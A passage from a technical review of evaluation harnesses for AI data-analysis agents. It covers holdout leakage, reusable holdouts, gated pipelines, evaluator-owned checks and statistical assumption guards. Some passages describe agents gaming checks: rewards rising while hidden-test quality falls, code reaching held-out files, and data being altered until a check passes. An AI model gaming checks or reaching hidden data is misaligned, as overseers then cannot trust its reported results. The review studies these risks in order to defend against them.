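The final step, when the harness runs the frozen model on the held-out rows, may leave another gap. If the model includes prediction code that the agent wrote, that code runs while the held-out file is present. A safer design would make the predictions in a second sandbox that doesn't contain the outcome column, then compute the errors outside that sandbox.

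### Data the agent can get elsewhere

Restricting file access cannot protect public data. The public dataset in the experiment, on the chemistry of wines, comes with scikit-learn, so a program can load it without opening the hidden file. None of the programs did this, but they had an easier way to get the data. A language model may also remember public data from its training.

One way to reduce this risk is to assemble the held-out data after the agent has finished. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had agents search for rules that combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three searches tried 661 versions in total and scored them on data up to 2016. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then scored each search's final rule on them once. The table compares each rule's typical error with that of a simple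 average of the forecasts:

| Search | Error on the search data | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% lower | 5% lower |
| 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three advantages shrank, and the third disappeared. The later data cover only 36 quarters, so even the second rule's advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Shin also warns that the model's training data may include information about those years, and calls such results "a guardrail rather than proof".

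Testing an agent's analysis on new simulated data prevents the agent from looking up or remembering the answers. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in particle physics, gives an agent up to 7.5 hours and web access to develop an analysis. The evaluators then freeze the analysis and rerun it offline on simulated datasets whose true values they chose. This method only works in fields where researchers can simulate realistic data.

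### How hidden data wear out

Held-out data can lose their value even if the agent never sees a row. If the agent gets a score for each attempt and uses it to plan the next one, information about the hidden rows gradually influences its choices.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used pure noise to show how selecting columns with held-out data can inflate a classifier's score on that data. They generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 held-out rows, each with 10,000 random columns and a random class. Their simulated analyst measured each column's correlation with the class on both sets and kept the columns whose two correlations had the same sign and were not very small. A classifier built from 500 of these columns scored over 63% on the held-out rows, although its true accuracy was 50%. Each column's chance correlation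 with the class on the held-out rows was only about 0.015, but combining 500 columns added 13 points to the score.

Reusing held-out data can produce larger errors when later questions depend on earlier answers. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, compares the two cases for k questions asked of a dataset with n rows. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the largest error grows in proportion to √(log k / n). If each question can depend on earlier answers, the largest error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). For 1,000 questions and 10,000 rows, these expressions equal about 0.03 and 0.32.

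The second figure is for a worst case, and agents tuning ordinary models seem to overfit far less. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents up to several hundred attempts on each of eight datasets. (Aaron Roth also worked on the 2015 study. He is not the Roth who wrote ml.) The agents received only scores from validation data kept outside their workspace. Those scores stayed close to the results on a further set that the agents never used. *AIRA_2* (2026) similarly reports that test performance kept improving when agents optimised against a hidden set.

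One explanation is that successful strategies are simple. Bertran and colleagues compressed the agents' strategies into prompts of at most 32 tokens (word fragments) and gave them to fresh agents without access to the validation data. The fresh agents roughly matched or beat the original result in 38 of 41 cases. A prompt that short can't contain much information about individual validation rows.

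These validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and an agent can quickly overfit a small one. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used results from six AI models to look for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent could see the six models' results, so the validation data was not hidden. But with so few models, it might have overfit similarly if it had seen only the validation scores.

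Roth's ml allows only one final test, so repeated use can't make the held-out data less reliable. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) similarly requires fresh held-out data after any revision guided by held-out results. An agent that tests many hypotheses in turn needs many results from held-out data, and there are two main ways to provide them safely.

### A separate slice for each hypothesis

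Sargsyan's harness divides the held-out data into slices before testing begins and uses each slice for one hypothesis. The agent may design its fifth hypothesis after seeing the first four results, but those results came from other rows, so the fifth test is as trustworthy as the first. This holds only if the rows are independent. If one patient has rows in several slices, for example, an earlier result still contains information about a later slice.

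Testing each hypothesis on its own slice of the held-out data reduces statistical power. With m hypotheses, each slice contains about 1/m of the pool, so 12,000 held-out rows split among 20 hypotheses leave 600 rows for each. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is 0.7 percentage points with the whole pool and 3.2 points with one slice. A two-point improvement would usually be clear with the whole pool but easy to miss with one slice.

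Someone must also fix the number of slices in advance. With twenty slices, a twenty-first hypothesis would have no data left. The method therefore suits a short list of hypotheses and a large pool of data. In Sargsyan's case studies, the harness confirmed three real improvements with about 720 held-out rows per hypothesis, but none of five proposed improvements on the small wine dataset.

Medical researchers often lack enough labelled data to divide in this way. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) therefore proposes procedures for testing successive versions of a medical algorithm on one test set while limiting the chance of approving any unacceptable version.

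### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues keep one holdout set for all questions and limit what each answer reveals. The analyst has full access to the training set but can consult the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. A typical question is how accurate a certain model is. For each one, Thresholdout works as follows:

1. It computes the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
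2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. Otherwise it returns the holdout answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

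Suppose a model is 81% accurate on the training set and 79% on the holdout. Thresholdout will most likely return 81%. If the training figure were 90%, it might return the holdout score with noise added, such as 79.6%, and reduce the budget by one. The noise makes it hard for the analyst to learn the holdout's peculiarities, which a series of exact scores could reveal. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When 20 of the columns carried a real signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

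In theory, the number of questions the method can answer can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But for 100 questions, up to ten of which may reveal overfitting, the formula in the proof requires about 55 million holdout rows to keep all answers within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Using a separate slice for each question requires about 166,000 rows in total under a standard bound. The experiment by Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee did not cover it.

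Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found the same problem more generally. Even with improved proofs, methods that add noise had better guarantees than separate slices only when both the dataset and the number of questions were large. In simulations, however, Thresholdout did far better than its guarantee, answering all 40,000 questions to within ten percentage points when the dataset had more than 5,000 rows.

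Rogers and colleagues developed a method called Guess and Check that uses this difference. It uses one part of the data to guess an answer and a margin of error, then checks the guess on the other part. If the guess passes, the analyst receives it unchanged. If it fails, the analyst receives a rounded answer from the second part, and the check becomes stricter for later guesses. In the simulations, the method gave better guarantees than separate slices did when the data had about 2,000 rows or more.

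Bertran and colleagues tested a version that gives the agent even less information, telling it only whether each new model beats the best one so far. With 5,000 validation rows, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin of error is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. Splitting the 5,000 rows into 50 slices of 100 would give a margin of about 19 points by a similar calculation, but it would provide an estimate for every model, not only the successive best ones.

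In these experiments, agents that received only yes or no did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. For tuning a model, yes-or-no feedback looks like the least burdensome protection. Sargsyan's error budget needs a p-value for each hypothesis, which this feedback does not provide, so separate slices remain the simpler choice there if there is enough data.

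## Phased pipelines with unit tests and stage gates

Hiding the held-out data protects the final score, but an agent can still make silent errors while cleaning the data and building features. To catch these errors before later steps depend on them, a phased pipeline divides the work into steps with stage gates between them, which are checks that must pass before the next step begins. Most gates run unit tests, short programs that each check one property of the output, such as whether a file exists or a column has missing values.

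### Six phases and five roles

Li, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *AutoKaggle*, describe an early system of this kind, which enters competitions on Kaggle. It ran on GPT-4o and o1-mini, so its success rates are out of date, but it is still a clear example of the design. The work goes through six phases in a fixed order:

1. Understand the competition's background.
2. Explore the data briefly.
3. Clean the data.
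4. Explore the cleaned data in depth.
5. Build features.
6. Train and validate models, then make predictions.

Five agents, each a language model with its own instructions, share the work. The Reader summarises the competition in the first phase. In later phases, the Planner writes a plan of at most four tasks, which a user can edit. The Developer then turns the plan into code. The Reviewer scores the other agents' work from 1 to 5 and suggests improvements, and the Summarizer writes a report for the next phase.

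The Developer first runs its code. If Python reports an error, the Developer locates the faulty part, rewrites it and tries again, up to five times. After three failures it compares the error messages, and if they look alike it may discard the code and start over. Once the code runs, the harness applies the phase's unit tests and passes any failures back to the agents. Each phase gets three full attempts, and the run fails if none succeeds.

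In the published algorithm, AutoKaggle can repeat a phase but can't return to an earlier one. This is a weakness because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, an error message often results from a mistake made several steps earlier. If a cleaning error first causes a problem during feature engineering, AutoKaggle can only rewrite the feature code.

### What the tests check

Li and colleagues list 25 tests for the three phases that change the data or produce predictions:

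| Phase | Tests of format | Tests of contents |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Files exist and open, training and test columns match, the outcome column is present, no column appears twice | No duplicate rows, no missing values |
| Feature engineering | Files exist and exceed a minimum size, columns match, the outcome column is present, no column appears twice | Number of features |
| Modelling | The submission exists and opens, and its rows and column names match Kaggle's sample | No duplicate rows, predictions in the same range as the sample |

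None of them checks the method, meaning how the agent arrived at the contents. The test for missing values gives the same result whether the agent filled the gaps with a median, filled them with zeros or deleted the rows. Li and colleagues write that tests of the cleaning phase should also verify that outliers are "appropriately managed", but no test on the list does so. (A later system, *DSFlow* (2026), adds statistical diagnostics to the workflow for this reason.)

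Their own worked example contains mistakes that these tests would miss. The task is to predict which Titanic passengers survived. The cleaning code drops the cabin column, which is empty for 687 of the 891 passengers in the training data. The feature code is then meant to derive each passenger's deck from the cabin number, but because the column is gone, it enters "Unknown" for everybody. The new column is useless but adds to the number of features, and no test checks for columns with a single value.

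The final report on the Titanic data also differs from the code. According to the report, the agent filled missing ages with the mean and missing cabins with the word "Missing", whereas the code uses the median and removes the cabins. These excerpts may come from different runs. Still, no test compares the report with the code, so a reader would have no warning of such a mismatch.

*Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024) describes Agent K, another system for Kaggle competitions with similar gates. Its tests are written by hand to work for every competition. For a table of training images, the test checks that the file exists, has an "id" column and at least one row, and lists only valid image paths. Further tests check several stages together, for example by loading a batch of data from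 all the tables at once. If one of these fails, Agent K can go back several stages, which AutoKaggle cannot do.

Grosnit and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass every test and still set up the competition incorrectly. This is possible because they kept the tests general. A test that isn't written for a particular competition can check that the outcome column has the right form, but not that the agent picked the right column. They suggest that the agent could write extra tests for each competition, but an agent that has misunderstood the task would probably write tests with the same misunderstanding.

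### Completion with and without the tests

Li and colleagues ran AutoKaggle on each of four competitions five times with its unit tests and five times without them. The completion rate was 0.85 with the tests (17 of 20 runs) and 0.10 without them (2 of 20).

Completion here means producing a usable submission file, which is weak evidence that the analysis is valid. The tests check that the submission has the right rows and columns, which Kaggle also requires, so they unsurprisingly lead to more well-formed files. The published scores imply an accuracy of about 0.76 for the single Titanic run that finished without tests, and an average of 0.78 for the five that finished with them. One run is too few for a firm comparison, but these scores don't suggest that the tests made finished analyses much better.

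Li and colleagues also sorted 149 errors from AutoKaggle's runs into types, such as wrong values and missing keys. All of these errors stop a program or make it run out of time. Li and colleagues did not count silent errors, so the study can't show how many of those the tests caught.

The difference between 0.10 and 0.85 probably also overstates the tests' contribution to completion. AutoKaggle moves to the next phase only when the tests pass, and the agents use the test results to decide what to fix, so removing the tests also removes feedback. Each phase also needs files in an exact form from the one before, whereas a pipeline designed without gates would presumably tolerate more variation in its input. Removing the debugging loop instead did about as much damage, leaving only one successful run, so the two effects overlap.

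The same problem arises in *LatticeMind* (2026), which describes a gated system for setting up quantum-mechanical simulations of materials. Removing the gate lowered the share of cases that passed from 100% to 58%. But the repair loop acts only on what the gate finds, so removing the gate also disabled repair, and *LatticeMind* notes that the result measures both together. A cleaner experiment would allow the same number of retries in both conditions and vary only whether the agent learns which test failed.

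### Cleaning before validation

The fixed order of phases can cause leakage. AutoKaggle cleans the data in phase 3 and builds features in phase 5, but it does not split the training data for cross-validation until phase 6. Anything it estimates before the split is based on rows that are later used to score the model.

This happens in the Titanic code. Before running five-fold cross-validation, it fills the 177 missing ages with the median of the 714 known ones and clips extreme ages and fares to limits based on the quartiles. Each held-out fold contains about 143 of the known ages, so they have already influenced the median that the model trains on.

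The standard way to prevent leakage when filling missing values is to leave them in the file and fill them inside a scikit-learn Pipeline. AutoKaggle's gate rejects this valid approach because it requires the cleaned training file to have no missing values. An agent could still pass the gate without leakage by filling the gaps with a fixed value or by dropping the affected rows or columns.

In the Titanic example the harm is almost certainly negligible. Medians and outlier limits don't use the outcome, and steps of this kind had almost no effect in Roth's experiments. AutoKaggle's feature engineering tools are a greater concern because they include target encoding and recursive feature elimination, which both use the outcome. If an agent applied them to the whole training file in phase 5, the fixed order would produce the more damaging kinds of leakage, and every test could still pass.

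The plan for the Titanic run includes a warning about leakage, but its remedy is for the Developer to encode and scale the training and test sets separately. This is wrong because the test set should be scaled with the parameters fitted on the training set. It also doesn't prevent leakage between cross-validation folds.

This affects the validation score in the agent's report but not the competition results, since Kaggle scores submissions on outcomes that AutoKaggle never sees. A company without such a hidden test would often have only the validation score. The Titanic report gives a validation score of 0.838, about six points above the average accuracy on Kaggle. Leaked medians can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Selection and chance are more likely causes, because the agent used this same score to choose the best of five types of model, and the Kaggle test set has only 418 passengers.

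### Checks that the evaluator owns

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that avoids several of these problems. The harness tests how well agents build predictive models from tables. An evaluator program splits the data before the agent starts. The agent gets the training rows with their outcomes and the validation rows without them, and never sees the test rows.

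The main difference from AutoKaggle is the form of the agent's output. The agent must deliver a fitted pipeline or a function that accepts raw rows and returns predictions, so all cleaning and feature building has to be part of the model. A run works as follows:

1. The agent takes up to eight actions, such as planning, exploring the data, building features or training a model.
2. The harness scans any code before running it and blocks access to files and the network. If the code fails, the harness restores the workspace to its earlier state.
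3. A set of checks looks for leakage, altered data and results that nobody could reproduce. The agent receives error messages and general hints.
4. When the agent has a model that works on raw rows, the evaluator scores it on the validation set and returns a single number.
5. At the end, the evaluator takes the model with the best validation score, rebuilds it in a fresh process and scores it once on the test set.

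Rebuilding the model from the submitted code in a fresh process exposes dependencies that a long session can hide. For example, the model may rely on a table that the agent changed by hand earlier in the session, with code it has since deleted, and so fail anywhere else.

The hints are vague on purpose. If an agent knew that a check looked for a count of missing values, it could run that count and ignore the result. A typical hint is that the latest model did not beat the best earlier one. In one published run on bank customer data, the third model had a validation AUC of 0.894, below the earlier best of 0.943. After this hint, the agent switched to another type of model and reached 0.951.

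Tsymbalov and colleagues also tested whether agents would optimise for the checks at the expense of the task. The harness gives each run a reward that combines validation performance with scores for planning and code quality. When agents were instructed to maximise this reward, it rose by at most 0.014, while quality on the hidden test fell by 0.04 to 0.05, a drop that the reward alone would not have revealed.

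The harness scans code for forbidden operations to protect private data, but this works only if the scan recognises every route to a file. If the private outcomes are on the same machine, a sandbox like Sargsyan's, in which the file doesn't exist, would be safer.

### Fixed and flexible order compared

Zhou and colleagues argue against rigid pipelines on the grounds that the best next step depends on what the last one revealed. GRACE-DS puts this to the test by running the same agents under different workflow policies. Eight language models worked on ten tasks, six times each, which gives 480 runs per policy:

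| Policy | Quality, all runs | Quality, scored runs | Valid runs | Runs that broke the protocol | Runs with a critical error | Recovery after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.536 | 0.604 | 88.8% | 1 | 4 | 7.0% |
| Four fresh attempts | 0.672 | 0.697 | 96.5% | 5 | 25 | 89.7% |
| Eight fresh attempts | 0.686 | 0.716 | 95.8% | 10 | 34 | 91.4% |
| No stages | 0.527 | 0.762 | 69.2% | 138 | 5 | 47.0% |
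| Fixed order | 0.655 | 0.779 | 84.2% | 65 | 0 | 70.3% |
| Flexible order | 0.754 | 0.779 | 96.9% | 2 | 1 | 93.4% |

A quality score of 0 matches a trivial baseline, and a score of 1 matches an untuned reference model. A run without a final score counts as 0 in the first column and is excluded from the second. Recovery is the share that still ended validly among runs with any error.

In valid runs, the fixed and flexible policies produced equally good models. The whole difference between 0.655 and 0.754 comes from invalid runs. Two of the eight language models, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B, account for 55 of the 76 invalid runs under the fixed order. They finished validly in only 38% and 70% of their runs, respectively, while GPT-5.4 finished every run under both policies. A fixed order therefore seems to do little harm when the language model follows instructions reliably, and it would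 presumably do even less with newer models.

The two policies also differ in more than how much freedom they give the agent. The fixed policy requires planning, exploration and feature engineering before the first model. The flexible policy lets the agent choose, but its instructions recommend building a simple model straight after the plan. It also doesn't let the agent finish early until it has tried at least two types of model. A fixed schedule that began with a simple model might close part of the gap. The fixed policy also gives an agent more rules to break because it prescribes the stage at every turn.

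The "flexible" agent can choose the order of its steps, but it can't choose which data it sees, skip the leakage checks or look at the test set twice. In the results, strict gates with a free step order did better than a fixed script, at least for the weaker models.

### Leakage and the value of separate stages

The policies with fresh attempts had far more critical errors than the others, and all of these errors were forms of leakage. Repeated attempts explain much of the difference. With one attempt, 0.8% of runs had a critical error. If every attempt had the same risk, 6.5% of runs with eight attempts would have at least one, close to the 7.1% observed. However, the flexible agents also validated more than five models per run on average, and only one of their 480 runs had a critical error.

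However, most of the reduction may come from continuing with one analysis instead of starting again, rather than from the stages. The agents without stages also kept their work from one step to the next, and they had critical errors in only five runs.

Some of the leaks may also have been harmless. One critical error is to fit a step on the combined training and validation rows. Since the agent doesn't have the validation outcomes, this can leak only the values of the other columns, which usually does little harm. The counts also include only the leaks that the checks detected. Tsymbalov and colleagues instructed agents in 120 further episodes to pursue the reward and deliberately not solve the task, but none attempted a forbidden action. As they acknowledge, this gives no estimate of how often the checks would block one, so the rate of misses remains unknown.

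They also removed single stages to see which mattered. Without a stage for exploring the data, quality fell by 0.065 under the fixed order and by 0.084 under the flexible one. Removing the planning stage from the fixed order lowered quality by 0.073, mainly because fewer runs finished validly. Removing the feature engineering stage made little difference under either order, because agents put those steps inside the model's pipeline. The steps belong there, so AutoKaggle's separate feature phase may cause leakage and bring little benefit.

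### Time and cost

The flexible policy was slightly faster and cheaper than the fixed one, but both used many more tokens than the simpler policies:

| Policy | Mean time per run | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 41 s | 1.0 | 2,400 |
| Four fresh attempts | 121 s | 4.0 | 10,200 |
| Eight fresh attempts | 251 s | 8.0 | 20,400 |
| No stages | 120 s | 6.1 | 19,900 |
| Fixed order | 121 s | 8.0 | 47,400 |
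| Flexible order | 101 s | 7.6 | 43,200 |

Shortening the flexible policy's feedback cut token use by about 10% and lowered quality by 0.02. The flexible policy was also slower to start. After two calls, only 35% of its runs had a working model, compared with 97% of runs that used fresh attempts. It caught up after about four calls and was ahead after six.

Whether the extra tokens are worthwhile depends on the task. The flexible policy beat eight fresh attempts by 0.068 on average, but it did worse on six of the ten tasks. Most of the average comes from a simulated nuclear fuel task, where the flexible policy led by 0.627. Across the other nine, its mean advantage is about 0.006. Its lead over a single attempt depends less on that task and is 0.14 without it. For an organisation that only wants a good model, several independent attempts may do nearly as well with half the tokens, if something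 else catches the leaks.

These results apply to modest modelling tasks, in which the instructions limited agents to a few hand-picked settings and ruled out automated searches. Agents checked so few models against the validation set that they were unlikely to overfit to it, and the flexible policy's average quality was slightly higher on the hidden test (0.779) than on the validation set (0.753). An agent that tried hundreds of versions would be more likely to overfit, which would be a harder test of the harness.

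### Other evidence on structure

Agent K, which was tested over longer runs, first works through the gated stages, then summarises its solutions and uses the summaries to guide a second phase without gates. Grosnit and colleagues compared it with an agent without gates that ran on the same language model for the same total time. Across 69 competitions, Agent K finished about five percentage points higher on the leaderboards on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). When they compared only the time spent in free exploration, the agent with summaries was 19% ahead of the one without. The gated phase therefore produced useful summaries, but it took about as much time as it saved.

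Outside data analysis, extra structure has a mixed record. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) found that only one of several multi-agent workflows beat a simpler core agent overall on general benchmarks, by about three percentage points. Structure helped far more in LatticeMind. A language model with documentation alone passed 1.4% of cases, and requiring it to list every stage, file and handover before writing any input raised the pass rate by 56.5 percentage points. The unaided model tended to leave out whole stages of the simulation, which such a list prevents. A fixed structure seems most useful when the correct steps are known in advance and the usual failure is to omit one.

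*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of 20 case studies of deployed agents. One agent always looks up insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. In interviews, the teams said they wanted control and a place for human experts to step in. These are good reasons for a fixed order even if it does not improve accuracy, because a reviewer who knows what each stage should contain can find mistakes more easily.

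## Compulsory assumption checks and automatic changes of method

The unit tests in a phased pipeline mostly check the format of an agent's output, not whether its statistical method suits the data. Every statistical method's stated error rates depend on assumptions. A guard can test some of these assumptions before the method runs and switch to another method if one fails.

### The assumptions of a t-test

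Suppose an agent compares the average spending of customers who received a discount with that of customers who did not. A common choice is Student's two-sample t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by an estimate of how much that difference varies by chance:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and s is a single standard deviation estimated from both groups. If the true averages are equal, t follows a known distribution, which software uses to compute the p-value. This distribution is exact only if the observations are independent, the values in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the two groups have the same variance.

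Unequal variances distort the false positive rate of Student's t-test most when the groups also differ in size. For example, if normally distributed groups of 10 and 50 customers have the same true average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 times as large in the small group, the test gives a false positive in about 13% of samples instead of 5%. This happens because the pooled standard deviation comes mainly from the larger, less variable group. If the ratio is reversed, the rate falls to about 1%, and the test misses more real effects. Welch's t-test estimates each variance separately and stays close to 5% in both cases.

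A guard could run Levene's test for equal variances and the Shapiro-Wilk test for normality. Each test treats its assumption as true unless the data give clear evidence against it. If neither test rejects its assumption, the guard accepts Student's t-test. Otherwise it might switch to Welch's test, or to the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the values. The guard could also question the plan, for instance by asking the user whether two rows can belong to the same customer.

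### Tea derives the test from declarations

*Tea* (Jun, Daum and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier design in which the analyst never names a test. The analyst declares the data file, the type of each variable, the study design, any assumptions and the hypothesis. Tea then treats the choice of test as a logic problem, in which a test is valid only if all its preconditions hold. It rules out tests that conflict with the declarations, checks the remaining preconditions on the data, and runs every valid test. If no test is valid, it uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

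Jun and colleagues tried Tea on 12 textbook examples. It chose the textbook's test in nine and switched to a method with fewer assumptions in the other three, where the data were not normally distributed. The switches did not change any conclusion at the 0.05 level.

In two of the examples, a test that Tea ruled out would have changed the conclusion. In one, which compared paired measurements, the correct paired test gave p = 0.031, while Student's test, which ignores the pairing, gave p = 0.107. Tea avoided this mistake by using the declared study design, not a diagnostic on the data. If the analyst doesn't declare which column identifies the participants, Tea treats all rows as independent. An agent that omitted this declaration would get the wrong test without a warning.

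Jun and colleagues acknowledge that Tea may be too strict, because it rejects a test if any precondition fails, even though some preconditions matter more than others. They also had not yet tested it with people who lack statistical training.

### DSFlow lets a model propose and diagnostics decide

Junfeng Nie and Xiaohui Chen presented *DSFlow* in November 2026. A language model interprets the request, but fixed rules have the last word on the method:

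1. The model proposes a plan with the task, the target column, the features and a preferred method.
2. A program checks the plan against the uploaded table. If a column is missing or the request is ambiguous, DSFlow asks the user. If the method is unsupported, the model has to plan again, and the program picks a fallback if the retries fail.
3. Diagnostics measure properties of the data that matter for the preferred method.
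4. A router keeps that method or overrides it.
5. After the analysis, the program checks the structure of the results and fills in a report. The report includes the requested method, the executed method and the evidence for any change.

The language model's part seems cheap and reliable on simple requests. Nie and Chen tried 25 prompts on each of two Llama models. Both returned a clarifying question in all four cases that needed one, such as a request to predict revenue with sales as the target, and in no others. The larger model took a median of 2.8 seconds per request and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

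#### Influential records

For the regression case, Nie and Chen added two extreme records to a set of 5,000 housing records. Ordinary least squares, the standard form of linear regression, minimises the sum of squared errors. Squaring gives large errors so much weight that a few records can shift the whole model.

DSFlow computes three measures for each training row. Cook's distance measures how much the model's predictions change if the row is left out. Leverage measures how unusual the row's features are. The studentized residual measures how far the row's price is from the prediction of a model fitted without that row. A row gets high priority if it exceeds the cutoffs for all three, or if its Cook's distance is more than ten times the cutoff.

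Three training rows did so, and DSFlow switched to Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight. The typical error on held-out houses fell from 127,139 to 100,131. Deleting the three rows and using ordinary least squares gave almost the same result (100,122). But only two of the records were artificial, so deleting three would have removed at least one real house, while Huber regression kept them all. Huber regression limits the effect of unusual prices, but not of unusual features.

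#### Rings that look like sectors

The clustering case has 1,000 artificial points that form a disc inside two rings. K-means, the most common clustering method, assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. It can't separate a ring from the disc inside it because both have the same centre. Instead, it cuts the rings into sectors. The silhouette, a common quality score, was highest with six sectors.

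DSFlow instead links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups with no links between them. It found the same three groups with every number of neighbours from six to 20. Because these groups differed from the K-means result, the router chose spectral clustering, which uses the links and recovered the disc and both rings. The gaps between the shapes were wide and empty, but a few stray points between the rings could link them and make the groups harder to find.

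### Wrong overrides and missed overrides

Nie and Chen then tested the router on 80 artificial datasets, half of which needed an override. They supplied the plans themselves, so the results don't depend on a language model.

| Data | Planned method | Correct method | Correct routes | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean linear data | Least squares | Least squares | 18 of 20 | 2 wrong overrides |
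| Two influential rows | Least squares | Huber regression | 19 of 20 | 1 missed override |
| Three round clusters | K-means | K-means | 20 of 20 | None |
| Disc and two rings | K-means | Spectral clustering | 20 of 20 | None |

DSFlow decided correctly in 77 of 80 cases. In regression, it wrongly overrode 10% of the valid plans and missed 5% of the faulty ones. With only 20 datasets behind each rate, the true rates could be as high as about 32% and 25%. The missed override may not be a mistake. The router examines only the training rows, and about once in 25 times both extreme rows will land in the held-out fifth of the data. The remaining rows are then clean, and least squares is the right method for them.

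Because the 77 also reflects a correction that Nie and Chen made to the clustering check, they froze the program and ran it on 40 new datasets. It chose correctly in 39, and the one error was again in regression. These datasets came from the same four recipes, so the result confirms that the router is consistent on such data but not that it would work on other kinds.

The router is also sensitive to its regression cutoffs. When Nie and Chen lowered them by a quarter, the router overrode all 20 clean datasets. In 800 clean training rows, about two residuals exceed the usual cutoff of 3 by chance, but about 20 exceed 2.25. Raising the cutoffs by a quarter or more left one wrong override and one missed override.

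A program that always used Huber regression and spectral clustering would have matched the expected method in only 40 of the 80 cases, yet its median accuracy was about the same as DSFlow's. The wrong overrides did little harm on these data because the more robust methods lost almost no accuracy when they weren't needed. In other settings, wrong overrides can do much more harm.

### The score of 42 out of 42

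Nie and Chen also compared DSFlow with three commercial assistants on the housing and ring cases. Each system analysed each case three times, and two people checked every run against seven criteria, for a total of 42 checks per system. DSFlow passed all 42, Manus 1.6 Lite 19, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 10 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant 8.

This is weak evidence that DSFlow analyses data better than its competitors. Nie and Chen chose two cases that call for an override, and DSFlow has a rule for each. The competitors were light or fast versions of their products, so the scores are little guide to how stronger models would do. DSFlow's three runs per case repeated the same computation with the same random seed, so its score is closer to 14 of 14. The two scorers, one of whom was an author, disagreed on 15 judgments and settled 13 in the author's favour.

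In two of its reports on the rings, ChatGPT explained that K-means was unsuitable and named better methods, but it had not run them. An automatic override addresses this failure by switching the method when a check finds a problem. It isn't the only solution, since Manus found the rings in two of its three runs without DSFlow's router.

### Why a preliminary test changes the error rate

Many statisticians object to choosing a test by first testing its assumptions on the same data. *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?* (Shamsudheen and Hennig, 2023) reviews decades of research on this practice and finds most of it surprisingly critical.

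The p-value of a t-test is correct if t follows its expected distribution across all possible samples. If a guard allows the t-test only on samples that pass a normality check, t may follow a different distribution among those samples. This can happen even when the data are truly normal, because a check at the 5% level removes the 5% of samples that look least normal. Shamsudheen and Hennig call this the misspecification paradox, because checking a true assumption makes it false for the samples that pass.

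The error rate of the whole procedure is a weighted average:

P(error) = P(pass) × P(error in the t-test, given a pass) + P(fail) × P(error in the other test, given a fail)

Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, measured each part by simulation. They drew pairs of samples with no true difference and used the Shapiro-Wilk test to choose between Student's test and the Mann-Whitney test. The table shows their results for 30 observations per group from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed. The normality check, at the 5% level, covered either each sample separately or all deviations from the group averages together:

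| Type I error rate | Samples checked separately | Deviations checked together |
|---|---|---|
| Student's test without a check | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Student's test after a pass | 15.3% | 61.1% |
| Mann-Whitney test after a fail | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Whole procedure | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The t-test often gives wrong results on skewed data that happen to look normal, but such samples are so rare that they barely affect the overall false positive rate. That rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.6% across all the distributions and sample sizes that Rochon and colleagues tried. They conclude that the procedure is formally incorrect but did little harm in these cases.

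A data agent could make the harm much greater. Rochon and colleagues point out that the high error rates after a pass would apply to researchers who kept collecting samples until one looked normal. An agent whose t-test is blocked can do something similar without new data, by removing outliers, changing a filter or transforming the values until the check passes. The error rate would then depend on what the agent tried, and the 4.8% would no longer apply. A guard should therefore run one check on a fixed dataset and choose the method itself, without letting the agent try again.

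#### Preliminary tests of equal variances

Checks of equal variances can raise the overall error rate even without retries. In the example with 10 and 50 customers, a standard test of equal variances fails to detect the difference in about 60% of samples, and the guard then uses Student's test. The check tends to miss the difference when the small group happens to vary little, which is also when Student's test is most likely to give a false positive. The whole procedure has a Type I error rate of about 9%, which is lower than the 13% of Student's test alone, but Welch's test would have kept it near 5% without any check.

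Zimmerman (2004), in *A note on preliminary tests of equality of variances*, advises analysts to stop using these tests and notes that they still appear in some textbooks and software. *Heteroscedasticity irrelevance when testing means difference* cites further studies in which such checks distorted the error rate, especially when the groups differed in size.

#### Small and large samples

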